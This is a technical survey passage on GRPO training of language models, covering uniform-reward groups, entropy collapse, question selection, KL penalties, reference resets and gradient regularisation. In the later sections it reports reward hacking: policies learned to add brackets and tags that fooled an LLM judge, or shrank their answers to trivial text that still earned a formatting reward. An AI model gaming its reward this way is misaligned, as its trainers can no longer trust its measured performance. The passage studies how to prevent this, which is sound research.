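Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to A_i. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives this from older methods in which a second network, the *critic*, predicts the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need a critic. The reward arrives only at the end of an answer, so every token in the answer gets the same advantage, regardless of how much it contributed to the result.

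The full objective also has a *clip*, which limits how far one update can change each token's probability. It usually has a KL penalty too.

When every answer in a group receives the same reward, the advantage formula gives 0/0. Programmers avoid the error by adding a tiny number to the denominator or, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) describes, by setting every advantage to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of the objective then does not depend on the model's parameters, so only the KL penalty can still change the policy.

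### The chance of a uniform group

Suppose the policy answers a particular question correctly with probability p, independently each time. All G answers are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. These two outcomes can't happen together, so the chance of a uniform group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Chance p of a correct answer | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
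| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 0.7 | 5.8% | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 72% |

The formula is symmetric, so a question that the policy solves 1% of the time is as likely to produce a group of answers with identical rewards as a question it solves 99% of the time.

Larger groups help a lot at p = 0.9 but much less at p = 0.99. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) calculated that most groups are uniform when the success rate is below 8.3% for groups of 8 or 4.2% for groups of 16, so doubling the group size only halves the threshold.

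Uniform groups are common. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a GRPO run on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, with 8 answers per question. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.77% had uniform rewards. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late.

Other measurements vary widely. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports uniform rewards in 28% to 45% of groups for models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly 30% to 99% per batch. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models were trained to use software tools, only about 20% of prompts gave any signal, even after very easy and very hard prompts had been removed. The share of groups with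 uniform rewards depends on how well the questions match the model's ability, so no single figure describes GRPO in general.

### Falling entropy makes answers agree

A policy's entropy falls as it concentrates its probability on fewer outputs. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time. On average, fewer than 1% of its groups of eight answers to a question are uniform, meaning that all eight receive the same reward. If the model then settles on a single answer to each question, right for 50 questions and wrong for the other 50, its average accuracy is still 50%, but every group is uniform and the training signal is gone.

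Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in their paper on *DAPO*, an open training system led by the company ByteDance, saw entropy fall quickly in their first GRPO runs, and the answers in some groups became almost identical. They traced part of the problem to the clip, which by default stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its earlier value. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012 in one round of updates, while the limit hardly affects a token at 0.9. Common tokens therefore become more common, and rare ones have little chance to catch up. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 kept entropy higher and improved the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, from 36% to 38%.

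Supervised training can also reduce entropy before reinforcement learning begins. Aphale and Liu trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on solutions to programming problems for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data, then trained each version with GRPO. Longer supervised training raised the success rate of a single attempt from 15.1% to 18.7%, but it cut the entropy of the model's next-token predictions from 0.227 to 0.120. After GRPO, however, the version with the least supervised training had the higher best score for solving a problem at least once in ten attempts, at 80.6% compared with 48.1% for the version with the most.

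In one run, GRPO reduced the single-attempt success rate of the most heavily trained version from 8.5% to 2% by step 200. Aphale and Liu put 2% into the formula and concluded that 85% of groups produced no gradient at that point. They calculated this share rather than counting it, and the 2% comes from 40 test problems, not from the training questions. A lack of gradient can't explain why the success rate fell. It could explain why the model recovered so slowly, although its ten-attempt score rose from 17.6% to 33.1% over the next 200 steps.

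They ran the same experiment with a second model, DeepSeek-Coder, which solved 35% to 41% of problems at the first attempt. At those rates, all answers should receive the same reward in at most 3.2% of groups. All four versions of the model improved slightly under GRPO, however long their supervised training had been.

Adding entropy doesn't always help. Aphale and Liu also tried *label smoothing*, which spreads a little probability over all tokens during supervised training. The smoothed model solved 60% of problems at the first attempt, but during GRPO its ten-attempt score never exceeded 21.4%. Much of the added entropy came from giving probability to useless tokens, as also happens with an entropy bonus.

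### Just before the signal vanishes

Dividing by the standard deviation prevents a question's updates from shrinking gradually as the policy masters the question. The next table shows the advantages in a group of eight, with and without the division.

| Correct answers | Success, divided | Failure, divided | Success, not divided | Failure, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
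| 6 of 8 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 | −0.88 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

With the division, the squares of the eight advantages add up to 8 in every mixed group. This total stays the same until the last failure disappears, and then drops to zero. Without the division it falls from 2 to 1.5 to 0.88 before it reaches zero. (These figures use the standard deviation that He and colleagues define, which divides by G. Some programs divide by G − 1, which makes the advantages slightly smaller.)

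The effect is stronger when rewards can take any value. Two answers with scores of 0.501 and 0.499 get advantages of +1 and −1, the same as a correct answer and a wrong one would get. If the scoring error is larger than 0.002, the update mostly reflects that error.

In the essay example at the start, the true spread in quality fell from 1 to 0.05 while the teacher's error stayed at 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the measured spread to 1 both before and after the fall. The part due to true quality falls from 0.89 to 0.10, and the part due to error rises from 0.45 to almost 1. The division doesn't change the ratio of signal to error, but it keeps the updates at full size when nearly all of the remaining difference is error.

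Checkers that give only 0 or 1 also make mistakes. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers, perhaps because of unusual formatting, and never accepts a wrong one.

| True success rate | Share of recorded failures that are really correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% |

On a question that the model always solves, about 8% of groups of eight answers would still contain a correct answer marked wrong, which would usually get an advantage of −2.65. If the checker always rejects the same format, these errors won't average out, and the model will learn to avoid that format.

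There is some indirect evidence that this matters in real training. Yu and colleagues used another language model to judge each reasoning step in answers to 500 problems. It judged 51.5% of the steps in wrong answers to be correct, yet GRPO gave those steps the same negative advantage as the mistakes. So when one answer in a group of eight fails, the advantage that is largest in magnitude applies to a mixture of good and bad steps.

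Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, reduced the weight of groups with many successes. They multiplied each advantage by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the share of correct answers and γ is a setting. With γ = 1, the lone failure's advantage shrinks from −2.65 to −0.33. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of mathematics problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.1% to 70.3%, and its single-attempt accuracy held steady or improved. Large updates from nearly mastered questions evidently do some harm. Plyusov and colleagues attribute it to lost variety rather than checker errors, because these updates strengthen the common solutions and make rare ones less likely.

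None of these studies ran a direct test, which would mean training the same model with and without the division, using a checker with a known error rate.

### A curriculum or a waste

Mishra and colleagues describe GRPO as a "natural curriculum", because it ignores questions that are too easy or too hard and learns from those at the edge of the model's ability. This seems largely right for easy questions, since little is lost by skipping prompts that the model will probably answer correctly again. Liu and colleagues found that, during most of training, a model that answered a prompt correctly every time in one pass through the data had a more than 80% chance of doing so again in the next pass for single-turn tasks, and more than 90% for multi-turn tasks.

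Ignoring uniform groups doesn't bias training either, at least in the version without the division. Averaged over many groups, including the zeros from uniform ones, that version's gradient is (G − 1)/G times the true gradient of the success rate. A question that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts contributes little because its true gradient is tiny, as in the flat region of the two-answer model.

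Uniform groups are arguably wasteful because they take as much compute to generate as useful ones, and writing the answers took about half of each training step in the experiments by Le and colleagues. They also limit learning on hard questions. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, so under GRPO the model rarely gets the chance to learn from a question it could learn to solve.

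He and colleagues found that runs with a larger share of uniform groups early on ended with lower accuracy. That share accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy across 245 combinations of model size, question difficulty and group size. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of GRPO at many points in training and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of questions with no correct answer and relative test scores. Neither finding shows that uniform groups caused the poor results, because a weak model facing hard questions will have many all-wrong groups and low accuracy for the same reason.

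GRPO assigns zero advantage to every answer in both all-correct and all-wrong groups. The interpretation of these groups as a curriculum fits the all-correct ones fairly well, while the objection that they are wasteful is strongest for the all-wrong ones.

### Choosing questions and numbers of attempts

Most remedies change which questions and answers the policy learns from and leave the regulariser unchanged. *Dynamic sampling*, from the DAPO system, is the simplest. The policy answers a batch of questions, and the system discards every question whose answers are all correct or all wrong. It then draws more questions until the batch is full. If 58.77% of groups are uniform, as in the run that Yu, Li and colleagues logged, filling a batch takes about 2.4 times as many questions as it would without discarding any.

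DAPO reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024. Four changes raised the score to 42%, and dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%, the largest single gain. Because dynamic sampling was added last, the result doesn't show how much it would help alone. The paper also reports that training with dynamic sampling reached the same performance in less time because it needed fewer steps.

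Others have found dynamic sampling less impressive. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, measured 905 GPU hours for DAPO and 528 for GRPO over the same number of steps. Le and colleagues tested GRPO with and without dynamic sampling on an 8-billion-parameter model. Plain GRPO averaged 49.9% accuracy over their six benchmarks. With dynamic sampling, the average was 49.6% after the same number of updates, which took three to five times as many answers. With the same number of answers it was 35.1%, probably because there were far fewer updates. A third comparison, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), also found no gain in accuracy, but it describes a filter that removes individual answers rather than whole groups.

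Dynamic sampling also doesn't help with hard questions. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that DAPO gives every question the same number of attempts, so it keeps discarding the hardest ones and concentrates training on questions of medium difficulty. The alternative is to vary the number of attempts. For a question that the model solves 5% of the time, the chance that every attempt fails is 66% with 8 attempts, 44% with 16 and 19% with 32.

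AERO, the method in *Train Less, Learn More*, begins with eight attempts at each question. If all fail, the model makes two more at a time until one succeeds or the budget runs out. This increased the proportion of questions with at least one correct answer by 26%. AERO also discards many surplus answers before the update. With the same total number of attempts as GRPO, it used about 48% less training compute and scored as well or slightly better. Most of the saving comes from updating on about 4.6 answers per question instead of 16, not from finding correct answers to hard questions. Because sampling stops at the first success, AERO may keep one correct and one wrong answer, which makes it look as if the model solves the question half the time.

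Two related methods also target hard or exhausted questions. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling randomness for each question based on that question's history, so that answers start to differ again. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the advantage of rare correct answers. However, when only one answer in a group of 16 is marked correct, its advantage is already +3.9, so increasing it would give a lucky guess or a checker's mistake even more influence.

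It is cheaper to predict which questions will be useful before the model answers them. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues trained a small language model to read each question and estimate the policy's current success rate. After 100 steps of practice for the estimator, their method, DEPO, used only questions with an estimate between 20% and 80%. At those rates no more than 17% of groups of eight should be uniform. The results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, were:

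| Method | Average accuracy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.9% | 528 |
| DAPO | 39.8% | 905 |
| DEPO | 39.4% | 530 |
| DEPO with DAPO's other changes | 40.3% | 530 |

DEPO got most of DAPO's gain with the same amount of compute as GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains over GRPO were smaller, between 0.3 and 1.5 points on three datasets. They were smallest on the dataset where most questions already suited the model. DEPO also trains less on hard questions than DAPO does, because the model makes no attempts at questions with an estimated success rate below 20%.

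Liu and colleagues used an even simpler predictor. They skipped prompts that the model had answered perfectly in the last one or two passes, which shortened training without reducing performance.

### Learning from uniform groups

The checker's reward is still informative when every answer in a group receives the same one. For example, the model could learn to avoid all the answers in a group of eight wrong ones. Subtracting the group's average reward removes this information, and several methods restore it.

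RL-ZVP, which Le and colleagues introduced in *No Prompt Left Behind*, uses normal GRPO for mixed groups. In a uniform group, it gives each token its own advantage:

all correct: +αH

all wrong: −α(H_max − H)

Here H is the entropy of the policy's prediction at that token, H_max is the highest such entropy in the answer, and α is a scaling factor. High-entropy tokens tend to be points where the reasoning could continue in several ways. RL-ZVP rewards them most in correct answers and penalises them least in wrong ones, so that the model can still try other routes.

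RL-ZVP raised average accuracy over the six benchmarks from 31.1% with GRPO to 33.9% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 49.9% to 55.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model. It also had a higher average than dynamic sampling, which used three to five times as many answers.

A short calculation, not taken from the paper, suggests why such a method can work. Suppose every wrong answer gets the same negative advantage. The average of ∇log π(y) over the policy's wrong answers is −∇p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so pushing wrong answers down raises p on average. Pushing correct answers up does too, by the same reasoning. But when p is close to 0 or 1, ∇p is usually very small compared with the gradient of any single answer, so the update is mostly noise. At exactly p = 0 or p = 1, ∇p is zero, and any consistent effect must come from the way the method weights the tokens.

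Entropy may not be the best weight. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained models on uniform groups alone and found that a method that estimates how likely each token is to be correct scored 3.2% higher on average than RL-ZVP. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) adjusted the advantages of wrong answers using a direction in the model's internal representations that separates correct answers from wrong ones. They found that the benefit added to that of an entropy-based method.

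He and colleagues instead add invented rewards to the group when they calculate its mean and standard deviation. If eight real answers score 0 and one invented reward is 0.1, each real answer gets an advantage of −0.35. Any other positive value would give the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Their method cut the share of groups without a signal to between 11% and 18% and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points. The drop in groups without a signal follows almost by definition, so only the accuracy gain is evidence that the new signal is useful.

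The size of the new advantages seems to matter little. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) adds artificial rewards of zero to groups of correct answers. By its formula, each of eight correct answers has an advantage of 0.33 with one added zero and 0.97 with eight, and more zeros raise it further. These larger advantages didn't improve performance.

*Self-distillation* adds information that the model's own attempts lack. *I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies GRPO to mixed groups as usual. When all 16 answers to a question are wrong, a slowly updated copy of the model is given the correct solution and acts as a teacher. At each position in a wrong answer, the teacher predicts the next token, and the policy is trained to match those predictions. On science questions from four fields, average accuracy rose from 56.67% with GRPO to 70.31%. GRPO used the known answers only through the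 checker's marks, so part of the gain probably comes from the extra information.

The teacher has its own biases, such as favouring a particular style of reasoning. In a simplified model, Zhang, Ma and colleagues show that giving the teacher and the reward equal weight throughout training would leave the policy halfway between the best parameters and the teacher's. *I-SDPO* avoids this because it uses the teacher less often as the policy improves, whereas a fixed KL penalty keeps the same weight. With 16 answers per group, *I-SDPO* uses the teacher for 19% of groups at a success rate of 10%, but only 3% at a success rate of 20%.

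Training on correct solutions sometimes helps no more than using entropy. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) tested RL-ZVP alongside ReLIFT, which adds supervised training on a teacher's solutions to the hardest questions. For both of the small models tested, the two methods scored within about one point of each other on text, image and video benchmarks, with RL-ZVP slightly ahead on text and video and ReLIFT slightly ahead on images.

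### Models that set the questions

A fixed set of questions eventually becomes too easy, as Hillis's fixed tests did for sorting networks. R-Zero, a system from 2025, trains a second model to write new ones. This *challenger* writes a question, and the *solver* answers it several times. There is no answer key, so the solver's most common answer counts as correct. If a share p̂ of the answers match it, the challenger's main reward is

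1 − 2|p̂ − ½|.

The reward is 1 when half of the answers match and 0 when all of them do. Its successors also aim for questions that the solver gets right about half the time. This target suits GRPO well. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows, under a simplifying approximation, that the gradient from a group is largest at a success rate of 50%. At that rate, fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers are all right or all wrong.

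The challenger's reward closely resembles the fitness of a parasite under reduced virulence with λ = 0.5. Both peak at one half and fall to zero at 0 and 1. Reduced virulence could lower performance in the counting-ones game, but a challenger's only purpose is to be a useful test.

Without an answer key, though, the solver's answers can differ simply because a question is ambiguous. If they split evenly between two readings, the challenger receives the maximum reward. The variance of the solver's reward is also at its maximum, but neither answer is better than the other, and the solver trains towards whichever happened to be slightly more common. Using questions with checkable answers, such as programs with tests, avoids this problem but restricts the challenger to subjects where such checks exist.

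## 2025 to 2026: Whether a KL penalty helps once rewards are nearly uniform

When every response in a group gets the same reward, the KL penalty is usually the only part of GRPO's objective that can still change the policy. Developers disagree about whether to keep it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the penalty, while the team behind Kimi K2 kept it.

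### What the penalty does on a uniform group

GRPO applies the penalty token by token. Let u = π_ref/π for a token that the policy has just written. The penalty for that token, as He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, define it, is β(u − log u − 1), which is zero when the two probabilities agree. Its slope with respect to log π is β(1 − u), so lowering the penalty pushes the token's log-probability with strength

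β(π_ref/π − 1).

If a token's probability was 0.5 under the reference policy and is now 0.9, the KL penalty's push is −0.44β, which makes the token less likely. If the probability is now 0.1, the push is +4β, which makes the token more likely. The upward push has no limit, while the downward push never exceeds β.

Suppose the model has learned to solve a question and all eight answers in a group are correct. The penalty moves the policy back towards the reference policy, including its mistakes, so failures become more common. The first group with a single failure gives that answer an advantage of −2.65, and the reward pushes the policy back towards correct answers. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) models GRPO with a KL penalty as motion around a fixed point.

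The two-answer model from the section on reward models gives a rough idea of where the two forces balance. The following calculation, which does not come from the literature, treats each answer as a single token, uses groups of eight, and assumes the reference policy is right half the time.

| Success rate | Push from reward | Pull from penalty, β = 0.1 | Pull from penalty, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
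| 90% | 0.21 | 0.040 | 0.0004 |
| 99% | 0.026 | 0.049 | 0.0005 |
| 99.99% | 0.0003 | 0.050 | 0.0005 |

The forces balance at a success rate of about 98% for β = 0.1 and 99.98% for β = 0.001. A small penalty therefore barely lowers the success rate on a single question that the model has mastered. The drop could be larger in real training, where answers run to thousands of tokens and all questions share the same parameters.

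In this table the pull does not fade as the policy becomes more certain, whereas the KL gradient in the earlier calculation does. The difference comes from how GRPO computes the penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that the average of the per-token formula equals KL(π ‖ π_ref). But the average of its gradient, over tokens sampled from π, is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward, as in RLHF, gives the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref), which does fade.

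Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why the direction of the KL penalty matters. They studied a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. When a model always declines, every response in a group gets the same reward, and the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref) vanishes along with the reward gradient. They point out that the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π) would not vanish. Within ten updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve.

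Sampling weakens that advantage in practice. If an answer's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0001, nearly all of the average pull comes from the one sample in 10,000 that contains the answer, and the pull from that sample is about 5,000β. Training may go a long time without such a sample and then make a very large update.

The reward signal also returns only if the checker detects failures. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the example of a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, both of which the checker accepts. The reward is then 1 for every policy. If the reference policy gives the correct answer 60% of the time and the trained policy 90%, a penalty on the change in the answers' relative probabilities pulls the policy back towards 60%. The reward never counteracts this pull, because the checker records no failures.

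### The Skywork test and other evidence against the penalty

He and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. They trained it with β = 0.001, then continued from that checkpoint in two separate runs, one with β = 0.001 and one with β = 0. In the run with the penalty, the KL divergence from the original model fell rapidly towards zero, and scores on AIME 2024 improved little once the trained model had become similar to the original. They set β to 0 in every training stage of the models they released.

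Oddly, the same small KL weight let the policy move away in the first stage but pulled it back in the second. Uniform groups may not be the reason. The Skywork system normally removes them from each batch, because they would otherwise increase the relative weight of the KL and entropy terms. If it did so in this test, the pull came from mixed groups, perhaps because the reward signal had become weaker. Removing the KL penalty also did not leave the policy unregularised, because training used an entropy bonus throughout, with a weight that increased whenever entropy fell below 0.2.

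Others have given more general reasons for dropping the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a technical report from the chip company NVIDIA, summarises the argument by the DAPO team and several others that models naturally move away from their starting point as they learn long chains of reasoning. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) cites DAPO and Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO without some of its normalisation, to support the view that the penalty restricts improvement too much. Removing the penalty also avoids running the reference model on every answer. *iGRPO* (2026) reports only marginal gains from several small values of β and recommends zero as the simpler choice.

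Liu and colleagues tested the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems with images. They divided its score on each of six benchmarks by the starting model's score, and the average ratio was 1.11 without the penalty and 1.05 with it. Almost all of the difference came from MathVision, where the score fell from 28.3 to 21.0 with the penalty. Two of the other five scores rose slightly, so the evidence against the penalty is weaker than it appears from the averages.

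### Collapse without a constraint

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues also trained the model with GRPO and two similar algorithms, none of which had a penalty towards a reference policy. Training collapsed partway through with all three.

They attribute the instability to GRPO's clip. When an answer has a negative advantage, the clip stops the update once a token's probability has fallen far enough, but it doesn't limit the update if the probability has risen since the answer was generated. A token that has become 100 times as likely then contributes a gradient 100 times as large, so a few bad answers can dominate the update. Capping the ratio of new to old probability at 3 kept GRPO stable, as did a KL penalty towards the previous policy, which generated the current batch.

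Their own method, CPGD, removes the ratio from the main loss and keeps both a clip and a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The clip mattered much more than the penalty. The average score was 1.11 with the clip, whether or not they included the penalty, and 0.86 and 0.89 without the clip. Without the clip, the answers also shrank to trivial text that still earned the reward for correct formatting.

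The experiment shows that something has to limit individual updates, but not that a reference penalty would have prevented the collapse, because none of the collapsed runs was repeated with one. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reported a similar result in small tasks where the reward came only at the end. GRPO learned the tasks with a penalty of β = 0.04 for moving away from the policy that generated the batch, but without the penalty its errors increased during training.

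*Where to Look* (2026), which trained a model to move to a given viewpoint, gives stronger support for a fixed reference. The model succeeded 24.8% of the time after supervised training. GRPO reduced this to 15.0% with β = 0.05 and to 9.4% with β = 0.01. The stronger penalty made the drop smaller, but the model did better without GRPO than with either setting.

### Clipping and small steps as regularisers

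A clip or a low learning rate limits how far the policy moves in one update, so each acts as a regulariser even when β is zero. However, neither holds the policy near a fixed reference policy, so small changes can add up. If a token becomes 1.2 times as likely in each of 25 rounds, it ends up about 95 times as likely as before. They also add no gradient of their own, so when all the rewards in a group are the same, the gradient stays at zero and only updates from other questions move the policy.

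*Rate or Fate?* (2026) proves that clipping has no effect on the main course of training when updates are small enough. Liu and colleagues found a large effect, even though the clip applied to only about 1% of the ratios. The two results are compatible because the proof covers small steps, while the collapses came from occasional large ones. Liu and colleagues accept that a lower learning rate or early stopping can reduce the danger, but they think the instability remains.

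Using each batch only once has a similar effect. He and colleagues compared one, two and four updates per batch. With two or four, entropy collapsed within a few training steps and test scores stopped improving consistently. With one, the model learned more slowly but did better in the end.

### Moving the reference policy

NVIDIA's researchers kept the KL penalty but periodically updated the reference policy, an approach they also called ProRL, for prolonged reinforcement learning. *Scaling Up RL* argues that the penalty can increasingly dominate the loss as the policy moves away from a fixed reference, so useful updates shrink. At each *reset*, the researchers copied the current policy into the reference policy and cleared the optimiser's record of past gradients.

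Training used β = 0.0001 and started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. It took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU hours. Towards the end of the first run, validation scores fell, with a sharp drop on Codeforces programming problems. After a reset with otherwise unchanged settings, the scores recovered and continued to rise. The final model scored 14.7 percentage points higher than the starting model in mathematics, 13.9 higher in coding and 54.8 higher on logic puzzles, though part of the logic-puzzle gain came from learning to put answers in the required format.

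Only the first reset is a fairly clean test, and even it changed both the reference policy and the optimiser state, so either could have caused the recovery. The later runs also added new training data and a penalty for answers that did not end properly, and at one point used 32 answers per question instead of 16.

Ackermann and colleagues tested regular resets, usually every 200 updates, on models that summarise online posts. They trained the models with a learned reward model and used a larger "gold" reward model to measure how often the summaries beat human-written ones.

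| Model | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets might seem to be no more than a way of weakening the penalty. The best policy in each stage is the stage's reference policy multiplied by e^(r/β), so after k stages it is proportional to

π₁(y) · e^(k·r(y)/β),

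where π₁ is the original model. A single stage with weight β/k would have the same solution. In one test, β = 0.3 with resets and β = 0.06 without them did reach similar scores from the learned reward model after 1,200 updates, as the formula predicts. But the gold score was clearly higher with resets. Reducing β in stages while keeping the original reference policy helped, though it did not close the gap.

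Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path training takes. Late in each stage, after the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model scored the policy's current answers more accurately. The next stage then started from a region where the reward was more reliable.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) goes further and resets the reference policy at every outer step of training. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) replaces sudden resets with a moving average of past policies.

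### Why resets give up the limit on total drift

With a fixed reference policy, Moya and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from it can never exceed

(1 − p₀)/β,

where p₀ is the initial share of answers that the checker accepts. The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy that starts at the reference. The objective, reward minus penalty, then never falls, so the penalty can't be larger than the gain in reward, which is at most 1 − p₀. With p₀ = 0.5, the limit is 5 for β = 0.1 and 500 for β = 0.001.

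They also show that the probability of producing accepted errors can change by at most √(K/2), where K is the KL divergence. This bound is informative only when K is below 2, because a probability can't change by more than 1. With p₀ = 0.5, the limit on K guarantees K < 2 only if β is above 0.25, so the bound gives no useful guarantee at the weights Skywork and NVIDIA used.

Resets remove even the loose limit, because each stage's divergence is measured only from that stage's starting point, and the final policy's KL divergence from the original model can be much larger than the sum of these divergences. For example, suppose a strange phrase has a probability of 1 in 10 billion under the original model and becomes ten times as likely in each stage. After ten stages, the policy always writes it. The divergences of the ten stages add up to only about 2.5, but the final policy's divergence from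 the original model is 23. If the phrase had started at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and taken 100 stages, the sum would still be about 2.5, but the divergence from the original model would be 230.

### Penalising a steep objective

Ackermann and colleagues propose dropping the reference policy and penalising the size of the gradient instead. Their objective is

J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the expected reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The GAN penalties in an earlier section act on a discriminator's slope with respect to its input, whereas this *gradient regularisation* acts on the slope of the reward with respect to the policy's parameters. To estimate the extra term, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. In one setting this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small beside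 the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the answers.

The argument is that a sharp peak in measured reward is often an error. If two answers mean nearly the same thing, their true quality should be similar, so a large difference between their scores suggests that the judge made a mistake. The proof assumes continuous outputs and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption fits text well.

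On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model won 44.2% of comparisons with no regulariser, 52.8% with a fixed KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. Resets did not clearly beat the fixed penalty at any of the three model sizes tested on AlpacaFarm, so their success in summarisation may not generalise.

Gradient regularisation has no effect where the objective is completely flat. Moya and colleagues note that if a checker accepts every answer, the gradient and the correction are both zero, however many of the answers are wrong. The method therefore doesn't disturb the policy on questions it has mastered, but it also can't move the policy out of a flat region where the checker misses mistakes.

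### Exact checkers and fallible judges

Ackermann and colleagues trained the same two models on the same GSM8K questions, first with rewards from fixed rules for correctness and formatting, then with a small language model judging correctness. The table shows true accuracy on new problems.

| Regulariser | 0.5B, rules | 1.5B, rules | 0.5B, model as judge | 1.5B, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
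| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rules, the KL penalty did harm or made little difference. With the judge, it helped the smaller model a little and prevented a severe failure in the larger one. Models trained without a regulariser had learned to add extra brackets and formatting tags that confused the judge. The size of these differences probably depended on β, since the experiments used a single untuned value of 0.05, which is 50 times Skywork's and 500 times NVIDIA's.

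This is the best evidence that the reliability of the reward explains much of the disagreement. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, stresses that even a rule-based checker can be wrong.

Whether a KL penalty helps against accepted errors depends on the reference policy. In small controlled experiments, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examined a case where training was already making these errors less common. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 removed that benefit and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. At other settings, training without the penalty led to a policy whose accepted answers were all wrong. The penalty pulls the policy towards the base model's mixture of correct answers and accepted errors, so it helps only if that mixture is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

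The checker's results alone can't show which case applies. Moya and colleagues prove that no method that uses only these results can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct answers, because the same results are consistent with different sets of correct answers. Their correction uses audits, which reveal whether some of the accepted answers are correct.

### Starting model, length of training and aim

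*Scaling Up RL* suggests another explanation for the disagreement, which is that removing the penalty makes sense mainly for base models without supervised training, and that a model which already reasons well has more to lose by moving away from its reference policy. The Skywork result counts against this as a full explanation, because that model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. However, Skywork's penalty was ten times as strong, and its reference policy stayed fixed. Training one checkpoint with each penalty weight, with and without resetting the reference policy, would help separate these causes.

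The length of training probably matters too. The Skywork penalty became a problem in the second stage, and NVIDIA introduced resets because progress stalled or reversed in long runs. A short experiment could miss both this harm and the penalty's benefit, since a policy may need many updates before it starts exploiting a weakness in its checker. None of these comparisons varied the length of training while holding the starting model, reward and penalty fixed.

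*Scaling Up RL* found that entropy fell sharply under GRPO without a KL penalty (β = 0) and that a small penalty (β = 0.0001) slowed the fall, as did DAPO's higher clip limit and an adaptive entropy bonus. *SAGE* (2026), by contrast, describes methods that weaken the KL penalty to increase variety. These methods can raise the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts, but they often cause instability, reward hacking or lower accuracy on a single attempt.

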